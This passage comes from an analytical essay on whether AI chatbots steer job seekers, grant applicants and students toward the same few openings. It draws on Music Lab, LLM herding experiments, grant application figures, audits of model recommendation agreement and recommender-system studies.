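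To check that the songs started without a reputation, the researchers asked visitors about three similar bands that were not in the market and one invented band. About 14% said they had heard of the invented band, a larger share than said the same of two of the three real bands.

Popularity made songs more popular. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the gap was wider in the second experiment, where popular songs were easier to see. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2007 that "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th of 48 for quality but came first in one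 world and 40th in another.

The comparison within each experiment is strong evidence, because who saw the counts was random. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker, because recruitment changed along the way. Women made up 36% of visitors to the first and 74% to the second, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. They also expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing and media attention add to it. A more basic difference for job seekers is that songs don't run out. A high download count could only make a song more attractive, whereas a high applicant count also means more competition for the job.

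In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a similar market with 12,207 participants and inverted the popularity figures, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

If a chatbot only repeats the reputations that people would have learned from rankings and friends, it directs them to the same few openings and changes very little.

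But Music Lab also suggests how a shared adviser could make herding worse. The eight worlds had different hits. Suppose that each of eight equal worlds has its own favourite, with 20% of the downloads there and 1% in each of the others. Across all eight, no song has more than about 3.4%. An adviser that steered every world to the same favourite could give that song 20% of the total. Word of mouth among graduates is also local. Each university and town has its own idea of a good employer, which partly spreads applicants out across a country. A single chatbot serving all of them could steer them to the same employers. The size of this effect depends on how much favourites differ from place to place, and they may not differ much for the most famous firms.

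AI models can also exaggerate the popularity they are shown. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models in place of people. Each model played 12,960 listeners with different backgrounds and tastes in music. Each listener saw 48 new song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Seeing earlier recommendations moved the listeners' choices away from the ones they made independently. On average, this shift was about nine times as large as people's in Music Lab when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when the most recommended songs came first.

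The more capable models generally did better, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when the songs were ranked. Hashemi and colleagues treat the comparison with people as rough, because the songs and the task were different. Their models also saw a running count of one another's choices, which a careers chatbot normally doesn't. The nearest equivalent would be a chatbot that reads lists of the most popular employers before it answers, and it might give those lists more weight than a graduate would.

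### When applying becomes cheap

In a newer version of the "older causes" view, AI has changed these markets, but it has done so by making applications quicker to write. Suppose a grant is worth V days of work to a researcher and a proposal takes C days to write. Applying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above C/V. If there are K grants and N equally good applicants, each has a chance of K/N, so people will keep applying until N reaches KV/C. When a grant is worth 100 days and a proposal takes eight, they stop applying once the success rate falls to 8%. If AI cuts the writing time to four days, twice as many apply and the success rate falls to 4%.

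If twice as many people apply and each spends half as long writing, the applicants gain nothing as a group. They spend the same total time writing as before, and reviewers have twice as much to read. If AI reduces writing time by the same proportion everywhere, applications double at every opening, famous or not.

Applications are rising. Recruiters handled roughly 291 for each person hired in 2026, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby cited in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026). LinkedIn's chief executive says that job seekers are sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). Both articles describe applicants and employers turning to AI, but neither figure isolates its effect, and the job market also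 changed a good deal over those years.

More recently, Workday, which sells software for managing staff, found that the median filled job drew 69 applicants in 2026, up from 58 a year earlier. *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post from Past the Bots, a business that sells résumé checks, reports this finding alongside another figure, that 84% of job seekers used AI tools in their search. The two figures don't establish that AI use caused the increase. In New Zealand, Neil Webster of the recruitment software firm Employment Hero also blamed floods of applications, some of them unsuitable and machine-generated, for employers' failure to reply to candidates, as Edmunds (2026) reported in *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*. Webster was giving an informed opinion rather than a measurement. On Handshake, as noted earlier, most of the extra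 crowding in the year to August 2025 came from a fall in postings.

Research funders count applications more precisely. The table covers two grants from the European Research Council (ERC) and two from the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA), the European Union's programme for training researchers. All four calls closed between August and November 2026.

| Call | Applications a year earlier | Applications in 2026 | Change | Expected success rate |
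|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC Starting Grants, for early-career researchers | 4,807 | 7,710 | +60% | 4.8% |
| MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships | 17,066 | 21,627 | +27% | about 7% |
| MSCA Doctoral Networks | 1,616 | 1,939 | +20% | about 8% |
| ERC Advanced Grants, for established researchers | about 3,330 | 3,458 | +4% | about 8.5% |

A change in eligibility rules could account for the whole 60% jump in ERC Starting Grant applications. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that researchers used to be eligible from two to seven years after their PhD and can now apply at any point in the first ten. This doubles the window from five years to ten, so if every year's PhD holders were equally likely to apply, applications would have doubled for this reason alone. The jump also fits the theory that people apply more when applications take less effort. The ERC's president,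 Maria Leptin, has said that language models help people write proposals much faster, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026).

Applications for ERC Starting Grants were already growing before the latest call. They rose by 22% in the previous call, according to UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026), and by 13% in the call before that, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). AI may have contributed to those rises, but the application counts don't show whether it did. The ERC also cut the number of Starting Grants from 421 to 373, which made a modest difference to the success rate. Even with 421 grants, the rate would have fallen from 8.8% to 5.5%.

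The other three calls give even less reason to blame AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, attributed the record number of postdoctoral applications to Europe's appeal to researchers, and the announcement by Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026), does not mention AI. MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026 Call* (2026) gives no cause for the rise in Doctoral Networks applications. Applications for Advanced Grants grew by 37% over two years, but by only 3.9% in the second year, according to the ERC (2026). Language models kept improving throughout, so easier writing alone would not have produced such an abrupt slowdown.

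In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a limit of six applications a year for each lead researcher, citing evidence that AI tools had enabled some to submit more than 40 in a single round. But it acknowledged that few researchers sent more than six, so these cases don't show that AI had raised total applications by much.

The number of papers is growing too. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, 38% more than in 2024, but AI research was booming, which would have raised the number anyway. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on cause than the totals from funders and conferences, because it compares researchers who use language models with those who don't. It identified users by looking for signs of machine-written text in the abstracts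 of preprints, the papers that researchers post online before or instead of journal publication. Researchers who started using language models went on to post roughly a third to 60% more papers than similar researchers who had not, depending on the preprint server. AI may not explain the whole gap, since people may take it up just when they have more papers to write.

AI was plainly responsible for an early surge in fiction submissions. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories alongside 700 ordinary ones within three weeks. Its editor, Neil Clarke, blamed online promoters who told their followers that they could make easy money with ChatGPT. So although AI wrote the stories, advice from other people had much to do with where they were sent.

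### Telling volume from concentration

An overloaded editor or recruiter can mistake a general rise in applications for a concentration of them, or the reverse. Telling the two apart requires comparing openings, because a rise in volume alone leaves each opening's share of applications unchanged, while a shared adviser increases the share going to the openings it recommends.

The test is therefore to divide the growth factor of the recommended openings by that of the others. Suppose that the openings an AI model recommends went from an average of 100 applications to 180, while the others went from 50 to 75. The recommended openings grew by a factor of 1.8 and the others by 1.5, so the ratio is 1.2. A general rise in applications can explain the 50% growth that both groups share, but the recommended openings received 20% more applications than that rise alone would have brought them. A ratio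 of 1 would mean that the advice had not changed how applications were distributed between the two groups.

Other things can also push the result away from 1. If people use cheap applications to take a chance on prestigious openings, as residency applicants seem to have done, applications to those openings will grow faster even if no model recommends them. If people instead apply further down their lists, applications to obscure openings will grow faster, which could hide a real effect of the model's advice. A fair test has to compare recommended openings with equally prestigious ones that were not recommended, and allow for changes in eligibility and in the number of places.

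Model updates could be used to test whether the advice affects where people apply. If it does, applications to an employer should rise relative to similar employers within a few weeks of a new version starting to name it. If it had only become easier to apply for jobs in general, there would be no reason for applications to rise at that employer in particular at that moment. Researchers would need dated records of what the models recommended and a count of applications for each opening over the same period.

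None of the surge figures above records which openings an AI model recommended, so they can't be used to make the comparison. Workday's figure comes closest to showing a rise in volume. The median job went from 58 applicants to 69, so ordinary jobs became more crowded, which would not have happened if the extra applications had all gone to a few favourites. But the median would be 69 whether the most popular job drew 300 applicants or 3,000, and it covers only filled jobs, which leaves out those that attracted nobody. Past the Bots also reports increases of 27% in financial services and 40% in technology and media, but layoffs and hiring freezes could explain the difference between industries as easily as advice.

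Applications rose in all four European grant calls, which fits a general rise in volume. But a chatbot might well recommend all four, because they are among the best-known sources of research money in Europe. Telling the two explanations apart would require the same counts from small foundations and national funders that few researchers outside their own country have heard of.

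## Do different people get the same recommendation?

Several teams have asked AI models the same question many times, or asked it on behalf of many different people, and counted the names in the answers. These audits record only what the models recommend, so they can't show whether people would act on the advice. Some teams also told the models more than others did about the person asking, which has a large effect on the results.

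### The same question put to many models

Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and collected 127,918 answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports that 90% of the answers about what to study named computer science. When Collier asked where to put $10,000, 98% of the answers that named anything recommended an index fund. When asked which book would change your life, the models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time.

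With shares this large, two answers picked at random will usually match. If 90% of answers name one subject, the match rate is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For the book, it is at least 53%. In the crowded market of 20 openings described earlier, it was only 20%.

But none of these recommendations is for something with limited places. Thousands of universities teach computer science, an index fund can take any number of investors, and a publisher can print more copies. The questions are also very broad, and each has an unusually safe answer to give a stranger. Models might agree much less about which of forty insurers has the best trainee scheme.

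Collier also left out most of what distinguishes one user from another. The models had no memory of earlier chats and no system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before the user's message. The agreement measured is therefore probably close to the maximum for these questions. When Collier added specific details about a person's situation, the answers changed. Giving the model a random number to choose with also changed them, and a later section considers this as a remedy.

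Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer didn't help, because they all switched to the same second answer. If every copy of a model ranks the options in the same order, ruling out the first choice leads them all to the same second choice. In a job market, this would shift the crowd of applicants from the best-known employer to the next best-known.

Neely adds that an independent recount of Collier's data produced slightly different figures but the same pattern. This supports the original count, but it can't correct for the choice of questions or the missing personal detail. Pooling 65 models also gives each equal weight, though most real users ask one of only a handful.

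Models agree less on questions with many reasonable answers. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes an informal tool that asks 12 models for their top three of almost anything, such as castles in Ireland or colours for a bedroom. It asks each model for its own independent opinion, then compares the model's list with the consensus of the other eleven. A matching item earns full credit in the same position and half credit in a different one. The models scored between 0.32 and 0.59, with an average of about 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These scores show considerable disagreement, but they aren't comparable with Collier's percentages because they also penalise differences in order.

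Project names are one of the few places where we can see people using the same AI answers. In *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) gave ten naming briefs to 19 models, in a total of 505 runs. Nine of the models agreed on names such as Ledgerly. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the number of projects called Ledgerly rose from 10 to 803 in 2026. Schipper started looking into this after finding other games called Glyphfall, the name of Schipper's own word game. Two of those games' developers said an AI model had suggested the name.

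A rise from 10 to 803 is hard to explain without a common source. But a duplicate name causes a programmer very little trouble, so people have less reason to avoid one than to avoid an employer with many applicants. A coding program may also have picked some of the names without anyone thinking about them.

### Lists that vary around the same core

Two people who type the same question into a chatbot may not get the same answer. *Study: AI Tools Give Wildly Inconsistent Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts asking for brand recommendations through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, a total of 2,961 times. According to Search Engine Land, the chance of getting the same list of brands twice was below 1 in 100, and the chance of getting the same list in the same order was about 1 in 1,000. Some replies named two or three brands and others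 ten or more.

The same core brands kept appearing, even when volunteers asked in their own, very different words. So nearly everyone can end up at the same few places even if their lists almost never match.

Suppose a model draws each list from 14 employers. Four core employers each have a 90% chance of appearing in a given list, and the other ten each have a 30% chance, all independently. The probability that two lists both include or both omit a particular core employer is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. For each of the others, it is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The chance that two lists contain the same names is therefore 0.82⁴ × 0.58¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. Yet each core employer would appear on about 900 of 1,000 graduates' lists. If each graduate applied to one employer picked at random from their list, more than half of the applications would go to the four core employers.

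So crowding depends on how often each name appears, and the rate of identical lists is a poor measure of that. Variation in the order could still reduce crowding. If people apply only to the first name and the model shuffles its four favourites, each gets at most about a quarter of the applicants, instead of one getting them all.

Answers can also change when the same question is asked again and still be systematically biased. Liberties, a European civil rights organisation, describes a test of voting advice from two AI systems around the Hungarian election. Identical prompts produced different lists of parties, and the same party could get very different percentage scores. Yet both systems tended to recognise people whose views matched Fidesz, while often misclassifying those whose views matched its rival Tisza or directing them to other parties.

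### Universities

Advice on where to study is much closer to the problem of limited places. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) invented 360 students by combining 40 nationalities, three genders and three levels of wealth. They tested Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral in versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. For each student, they asked each model ten times to recommend three universities where the student had a good chance of being accepted for a master's degree.

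Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations went to universities in the United States and the United Kingdom, which have only about 19% of the 1,503 universities in the QS ranking used as the study's catalogue. The models also differed widely in how much of the catalogue they covered. Of the 197 American universities in it, Gemma named about 21, Llama 47 and Mistral 85. Llama named one of the 46 Indian universities, and the other two models named none.

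Llama's recommendations were the most varied overall, covering 481 universities in 58 countries, but that count doesn't show how often each university was recommended. If ten universities shared 80% of the recommendations equally and the other 471 shared the remaining 20% equally, the effective number of universities would be only about 16. Shailya and colleagues were studying bias and did not report each university's share, so their published totals don't show how crowded the most recommended universities would be.

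Their results do show that personal details change the advice. They scored each university's reputation from 1 (the top of the ranking) to 0 (rank 1,200 or below). Mistral's recommendations averaged 0.96 for students who described their financial background as high-class and 0.57 for those who described it as low-class. These scores correspond to average ranks of about 44 and 514. Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap.

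This bias would reduce crowding at the top universities, because rich and poor students who get different lists compete less with each other. But it would do so by steering poorer students towards less selective universities, regardless of their marks or the scholarships they could win. It also wouldn't reduce crowding within each wealth group. Even if the three groups were equal in size and their lists never overlapped, two random students would still get the same recommendation a third as often as two students from the same group.

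Asking for universities within easy reach of home had a larger and less predictable effect. The average reputation score of Llama's recommendations fell from 0.85 to 0.54, but the universities were only somewhat nearer. Each model was also rated on how well it covered a country's universities, by number and by reputation. When the question mentioned the student's region, Llama's rating fell from above 0.8 to zero for Italy, Japan and Germany, but rose for Nigeria. Ratings for India and Brazil stayed at zero for all three models. A local student can therefore get a different answer that still doesn't draw on the local universities.

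*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, cites an earlier university study by Gupta and Ranjan in which top-ranked institutions made up 72% of model suggestions but less than 9% of real enrolment. Enrolment is a poor comparison for measuring herding because elite universities have few places, so their share would be small even if every student in the country applied to them. Their share of applications would be a better comparison.

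### Occupations and the way people ask

When people ask for a type of job rather than an employer, models suggest a wide range of job titles. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from the Llama family with 300,000 prompts. Each prompt asked about work for a friend who had just lost a job and might have to return to their home country. The prompts varied in language and in the friend's country of origin and pronouns.

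In English, the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions made 281,124 job suggestions. Only 4% were distinct titles, but that is still more than 11,600. Some of these are surely different names for nearly the same job, and the percentage falls as a model makes more suggestions, so neither number measures concentration directly. An occupation also includes many openings, so a thousand people who are told "project manager" can apply to a thousand different employers.

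The models' stereotypes affected which jobs they recommended to whom. Some versions steered women from poorer countries towards cleaning and caring work and men from richer ones towards management. The instruction-trained models recommended a more similar mix of jobs to people of every country and gender. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is, but it also means that nationality and gender no longer spread applicants across different jobs. A fairer model has to use skills, interests and location to do that.

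How people phrase their questions may affect the recommendations they get more than any label they attach to themselves does. In research on financial advice that MIT Sloan describes, women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery" in their prompts, and men words such as "crypto" and "growth". These wording differences accounted for about two-thirds of the gender gap in wealth outcomes. The other third came from the model changing its advice when the same prompt carried a different gender label.

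The university audit and Collier's experiment both removed this natural variation in wording by using fixed templates, so they probably overstate how often real users would get the same answer. The overstatement may be limited, since volunteers in the brand experiment wrote their own prompts and still got the same core names. It could be larger for jobs, though, because people usually reveal more about themselves when looking for an employer than when looking for a brand.

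### Experts and journals

Asking a model to name leading physicists is a reasonable proxy for choices that depend on reputation, such as choosing a doctoral supervisor, who can take only a few students. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models for physicists by field, period and seniority, three times a day for a month. Scholars based in the United States made up about 30% of the physicists in the reference publication records, but more than half of the recommendations. The models also favoured highly cited physicists, especially when the list was short.

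All six models ran at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from how a model chooses its words. Answers to identical prompts still changed over the month, most of all for the larger version of Llama 3.1, so a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the same names.

In a second study also titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) asked 22 models to recommend physicists at seven temperature settings from 0 to 2, where higher settings make answers more random. Higher temperatures made the names vary more from one request to the next, but also produced more unusable answers. They barely changed the mix of genders or ethnicities, how similar the physicists' careers were, or how closely the physicists were connected through co-authorship. Espín-Noboa and Méndez conclude that more randomness doesn't meaningfully diversify the recommendations.

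This conclusion is too pessimistic about crowding. Suppose that a model at low temperature sends 200 students to the same five famous physicists, and at high temperature spreads them across 50 equally famous ones. Each physicist now gets four enquiries instead of 40, although the mix of careers and backgrounds hasn't changed and less famous physicists still get none. Spreading recommendations among famous people relieves the most crowded openings but doesn't help those that the model doesn't recommend. The measures in this study mostly detect whether those neglected openings gain.

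Web search had a similarly mixed effect. Espín-Noboa and Méndez turned it on for two Gemini models and found that the names generally became less consistent over time. But the mix of genders and ethnicities narrowed, and the recommended scholars' careers became slightly more alike. Search may therefore give people different names from a narrower range of scholars. Two models from one company are too few to show whether this holds for chatbots in general.

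Reputation matters most clearly in the choice of a journal, but the evidence on journals comes from models acting as judges rather than advisers. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache asked four models to score fictional candidates out of ten for jobs, scholarships, grants and loans. The candidates' credentials differed only in their institution and where they had published. A paper in *Nature* was worth 1.94 points more than one in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. The difference between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Guayaquil was only 0.34 points.

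Journal prestige clearly has a large effect on the models' judgments of candidates. *Nature* is very selective, so a paper there is some evidence of a candidate's quality, but an adviser given an average manuscript should suggest another journal. The result therefore doesn't show that the models would tell every author to submit to *Nature*. The effect varied between models, from 0.88 points for a small Llama model to 2.94 for Claude Haiku 4.5. To measure the advice itself, researchers would have to give models many real abstracts from one field and count the journals they name. The same design would work for grant calls, with researchers' profiles in place of abstracts, and for contests, with finished entries.

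### What survives of the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known general evidence that models give similar answers is about open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from every model they tested to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. To measure how similar the answers were, they used software that turns each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with related meanings. Two unrelated texts score close to 0, and two identical ones score 1.

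In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is far too easy. Random pairs mostly answer different requests, so they share no topic or format. Any two sensible answers to the same request will look alike by comparison, whether people or models wrote them. A fairer baseline is a pair of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

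Using the original data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of different ideas have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8, depending on how one decides that two ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all same-request pairs exceed 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs of answers to the same request are therefore two to three times as likely to exceed 0.8 as pairs of different ideas, but the gap is much smaller than it first appeared.

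Under the new baseline, an average similarity of 0.71 between two models is about what two different ideas would score, so some pairs of models may be giving different answers in a similar style.

For advice on openings, it is better to count the ideas in the answers than to measure how similar their text is. Two polite replies that recommend different banks can score as more similar than two that recommend the same bank in different words. Schaeffer and colleagues counted ideas for metaphors about time, the main example in the original paper by Jiang and colleagues, which had described two clusters of answers, one around a river and one around a weaver. In the reanalysis, the river appeared in 90% of 2,150 answers from the original models, and weaving in only 3%. Among 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, the river appeared in 81%.

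The critique strengthens the case for herding because it replaces two clusters with one dominant answer and a long tail of rare ones. Of the 750 answers, 617 gave a single metaphor rather than several, and 85% of those used the river. Two of these answers picked at random would match at least 72% of the time, which corresponds to an effective number of at most 1.4. The long tail shows that the models can produce alternatives, but it does little to reduce crowding on the most common answer while 85% of users get the same one.

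However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which included love, travel and food. On average across all twelve, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers they could classify. This implies an average agreement rate of at least 23%, which would still be serious in a market with many equally good openings.

So far, newer models don't seem to repeat themselves less than older ones. Across the 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity of each model's answers to the same request was 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues found for an older set. Neither team tested the newest generation.

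### Whether a second model helps

If people used different models, they might get different advice even if each model always gave the same answer. How much this reduces herding depends on how often the models agree and how evenly users are divided among them. Suppose that two answers from the same model match 60% of the time, for either of two models. The table shows how often two random users would get the same answer when some users switch from one model to the other.

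| Agreement between the two models | Everyone uses one model | Users split 80/20 | Users split 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 54% | 50% |
| 55% | 60% | 58% | 58% |

If users split evenly between two models, two users have the same model half the time and different models the other half. The middle row then gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%. A second model makes much difference only if it often disagrees with the first and many people use it. An even split is unrealistic for now because ChatGPT has a large lead over its rivals.

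Jiang and colleagues also tested how easily one can tell models apart. For each request, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 would have come from one model if each had a style entirely its own. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would have come from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. So the models overlap considerably but are far from interchangeable.

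Mistakes may overlap more than good answers do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the source of the simulated job markets described earlier, compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Wrong answers overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

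If advice follows the same pattern, competition between leading chatbots will protect applicants less as the chatbots improve. If one good model underrates a regional insurer, the next probably will too. However, a question about where to apply may have dozens of right answers, while a test question has only one. Two accurate models could avoid the same bad employers and still recommend different good ones. The scores from Magic Numbers' tool suggest that models do differ on such questions, though many of the 12 it covers are small, cheap versions.

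People can also combine several models' answers in a way that makes crowding worse. Someone who asks two chatbots and applies only to the employers both mention ends up with the most popular names, while applying to every employer either one mentions gives a longer list. Magic Numbers' tool similarly adds up the models' answers like an Olympic medal table. If eleven models each name the same employer 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them name that employer about 75% of the time. Users who follow the majority would then get the same recommendation more often than users who follow any single model.

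### What people would otherwise have consulted

High agreement between AI answers is a new problem only if people would have agreed less without AI. The river metaphor is at least as old as Heraclitus, so people asked for a metaphor about time might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

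Studies that do compare models with people have mixed results. A study in *PNAS Nexus*, reported in Supercar Blondie's *Researchers tested over 20 AI models*, gave creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The models were individually at least as creative as the people, but their answers as a group were much more alike. Ballestero and colleagues found the same in the game described earlier, which rewarded players for giving different answers.

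By contrast, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, found that AI programs analysing data varied about as much in their choice of methods as human researchers do. Analysing data involves many decisions, each of which can make two runs diverge, whereas naming an employer involves only one. The creativity tests are therefore probably a better guide to short recommendations, while the data-analysis result may apply better when a chatbot discusses someone's plans at length.

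Without AI, people usually find openings by reading rankings, typing a few words into a search engine or asking someone they trust. A published ranking is more consistent than any chatbot because every reader sees the same list, although they may choose different entries from it. Barolo and colleagues note that traditional tools for finding scholars, such as Google Scholar, rely mainly on citation counts, which favour people who are already well known.

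Mentors' recommendations differ more because, like other word of mouth, their advice is local. Suppose 1,000 graduates come from 20 universities, 50 from each. Each university's careers adviser recommends five employers: two national ones, which are the same at every university, and three local ones, which are different at each. Each graduate applies to one employer, and the applications are spread evenly over the five. Each national employer then gets 200 applications, and each of the 60 local employers gets ten. Two graduates chosen at random have about a 9% chance of applying to the same employer.

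Now all the graduates switch to a chatbot that recommends five national employers, including the original two. The agreement rate rises to 20%, but the original two still get 200 applications each. The other three national employers now also get 200 each, and the 60 local ones get none. If the graduates had already been choosing evenly among the top five employers in a national ranking, and those were the same five, switching to the chatbot would have changed nothing.

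## Do people follow the advice, and do their choices narrow?

Audits show what AI models recommend, but crowding also depends on what people do with the advice. Most of the evidence on this comes from shoppers, investors and programmers rather than applicants, and some of it predates chatbots. One finding is that advice can broaden each user's choices while narrowing the choices of the group as a whole.

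### Wider for each person, narrower for the group

Suppose one graduate has heard only of an insurer and another only of a brewery, and each would apply to the employer they know. A chatbot then tells both about the same bank. Each now knows of two employers instead of one. But if both like the bank best and have time for only one application, they will both apply to the bank, and the number of employers they apply to between them falls from two to one.

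If graduates can send more applications, the result depends on how many of them get the advice. When the two graduates each apply to the bank as well as to their original employer, their four applications reach three employers, and the effective number of openings rises from 2 to 2.7. Suppose instead that 100 graduates each know a different employer and all add the same bank. Each applies to twice as many employers as before, but half of the 200 applications go to the bank, and the effective number falls from 100 to just under 4. The original 100 employers still get one application each, so only their share of the total has fallen.

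Researchers distinguish between individual diversity, the range of things one person chooses, and aggregate diversity, the range of everyone's choices combined. The blog post *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (2009) responds to people who conclude that diversity must have risen because Netflix has shown them films they would never have found. They may be right about their own viewing, but they can't see what everyone else found. Surveys of job seekers have the same limitation. In the survey of career changers mentioned earlier, 18% had received a suggestion for a career they had not considered, but it could have been the same career for all of them.

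### Recommender systems before chatbots

The argument in that post comes from *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009). Fleder and Hosanagar studied collaborative filters, the systems behind "customers who bought this also bought" panels. These systems learn from past sales, so they rarely recommend a product that few people have bought, however good it is.

Their simplest model has two products, white and black, and customers who buy one after another. Without recommendations, 70% of customers would choose white. The system recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and half the customers accept the recommendation. While white is ahead, it gets all the sales to people who follow the advice and 70% of the rest, or 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%. While black is ahead, white gets only 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. A lead that lasts long enough sustains itself. White's share of sales settles at 85%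 about 73% of the time and at 35% the other 27%, so a few early sales can make the less popular product win.

With these tastes, the product fewer customers prefer can stay ahead only if more than about 29% of customers follow the recommendation. If only 20% follow it, white still gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of sales while black is ahead, so white soon retakes the lead and settles at 76%. Below the 29% threshold, the advice only makes the favourite somewhat more popular than it would have been.

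Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated a shop with 50 customers and 50 products. Each customer initially knew of most of the mainstream products and a few that suited their own tastes. A recommendation made the customer permanently aware of a product and more likely to choose it for that one purchase. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales. The crowded market of 20 openings described earlier would score 0.66. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

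| System | Gini coefficient | Products each person knew | Different products each person bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 | 5.98 | 1.67 |
| Basic collaborative filter | 0.81 | 6.33 | 1.47 |
| Filter that marks down popular products | 0.74 | 6.79 | 1.83 |
| List of the five best-sellers | 0.85 | – | – |

On average across runs, people bought a wider range of things with the filter that marked down popular products, but sales still became slightly more concentrated. In 17% of runs, sales became more spread out instead.

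Most of the concentration arose because a recommendation made people more likely to choose a product, beyond simply telling them it existed. When Fleder and Hosanagar removed that extra influence, the Gini coefficient rose by 1.4% with the basic filter and fell by 1.4% with the other. A chatbot that mentions an employer among thirty others may therefore have much less effect on crowding than one that calls the same employer the best choice.

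As the last row of the table shows, both filters concentrated sales more than no advice did, but less than an older source of advice, the best-seller list. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* describes a Spotify experiment that fits this pattern. Some users received podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, while others received the podcasts most popular with their demographic group. Personalised recommendations made each listener's podcasts less varied but made the podcasts of all listeners together more varied. They also affected what people streamed in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed. Chatbots might therefore spread applicants out if they replace a national ranking that everyone reads, even while each applicant considers a narrower range.

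### A test with a million shoppers

A simulation depends on its assumptions about how people choose, so a test on real customers is stronger evidence. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) uses an experiment that one of North America's largest retailers ran on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013, with 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. The retailer randomly chose a little over a tenth of the visitors to see products that other viewers of the same item had also viewed. A similar number saw products that buyers of the item had also bought, and everyone else saw no recommendations.

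Among visitors who saw the purchase-based recommendations, the best-selling type of product made up 5.6% of all purchases, compared with 2.2% in the group without recommendations. The five best-selling types together made up 14.5% instead of 10.0%. Individual shoppers did not clearly narrow their purchases, but most buyers bought only one item during the fortnight, which makes a change in personal range hard to detect. The best-selling type shared buyers with 61 other types, up from 43, which suggests that shoppers were trying more kinds of product even as their purchases converged on the same ones.

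Less popular products also sold more than they would have without recommendations. Their market share fell only because popular products gained even more. Total sales grew, with the average buyer purchasing 2.56 items instead of 2.44.

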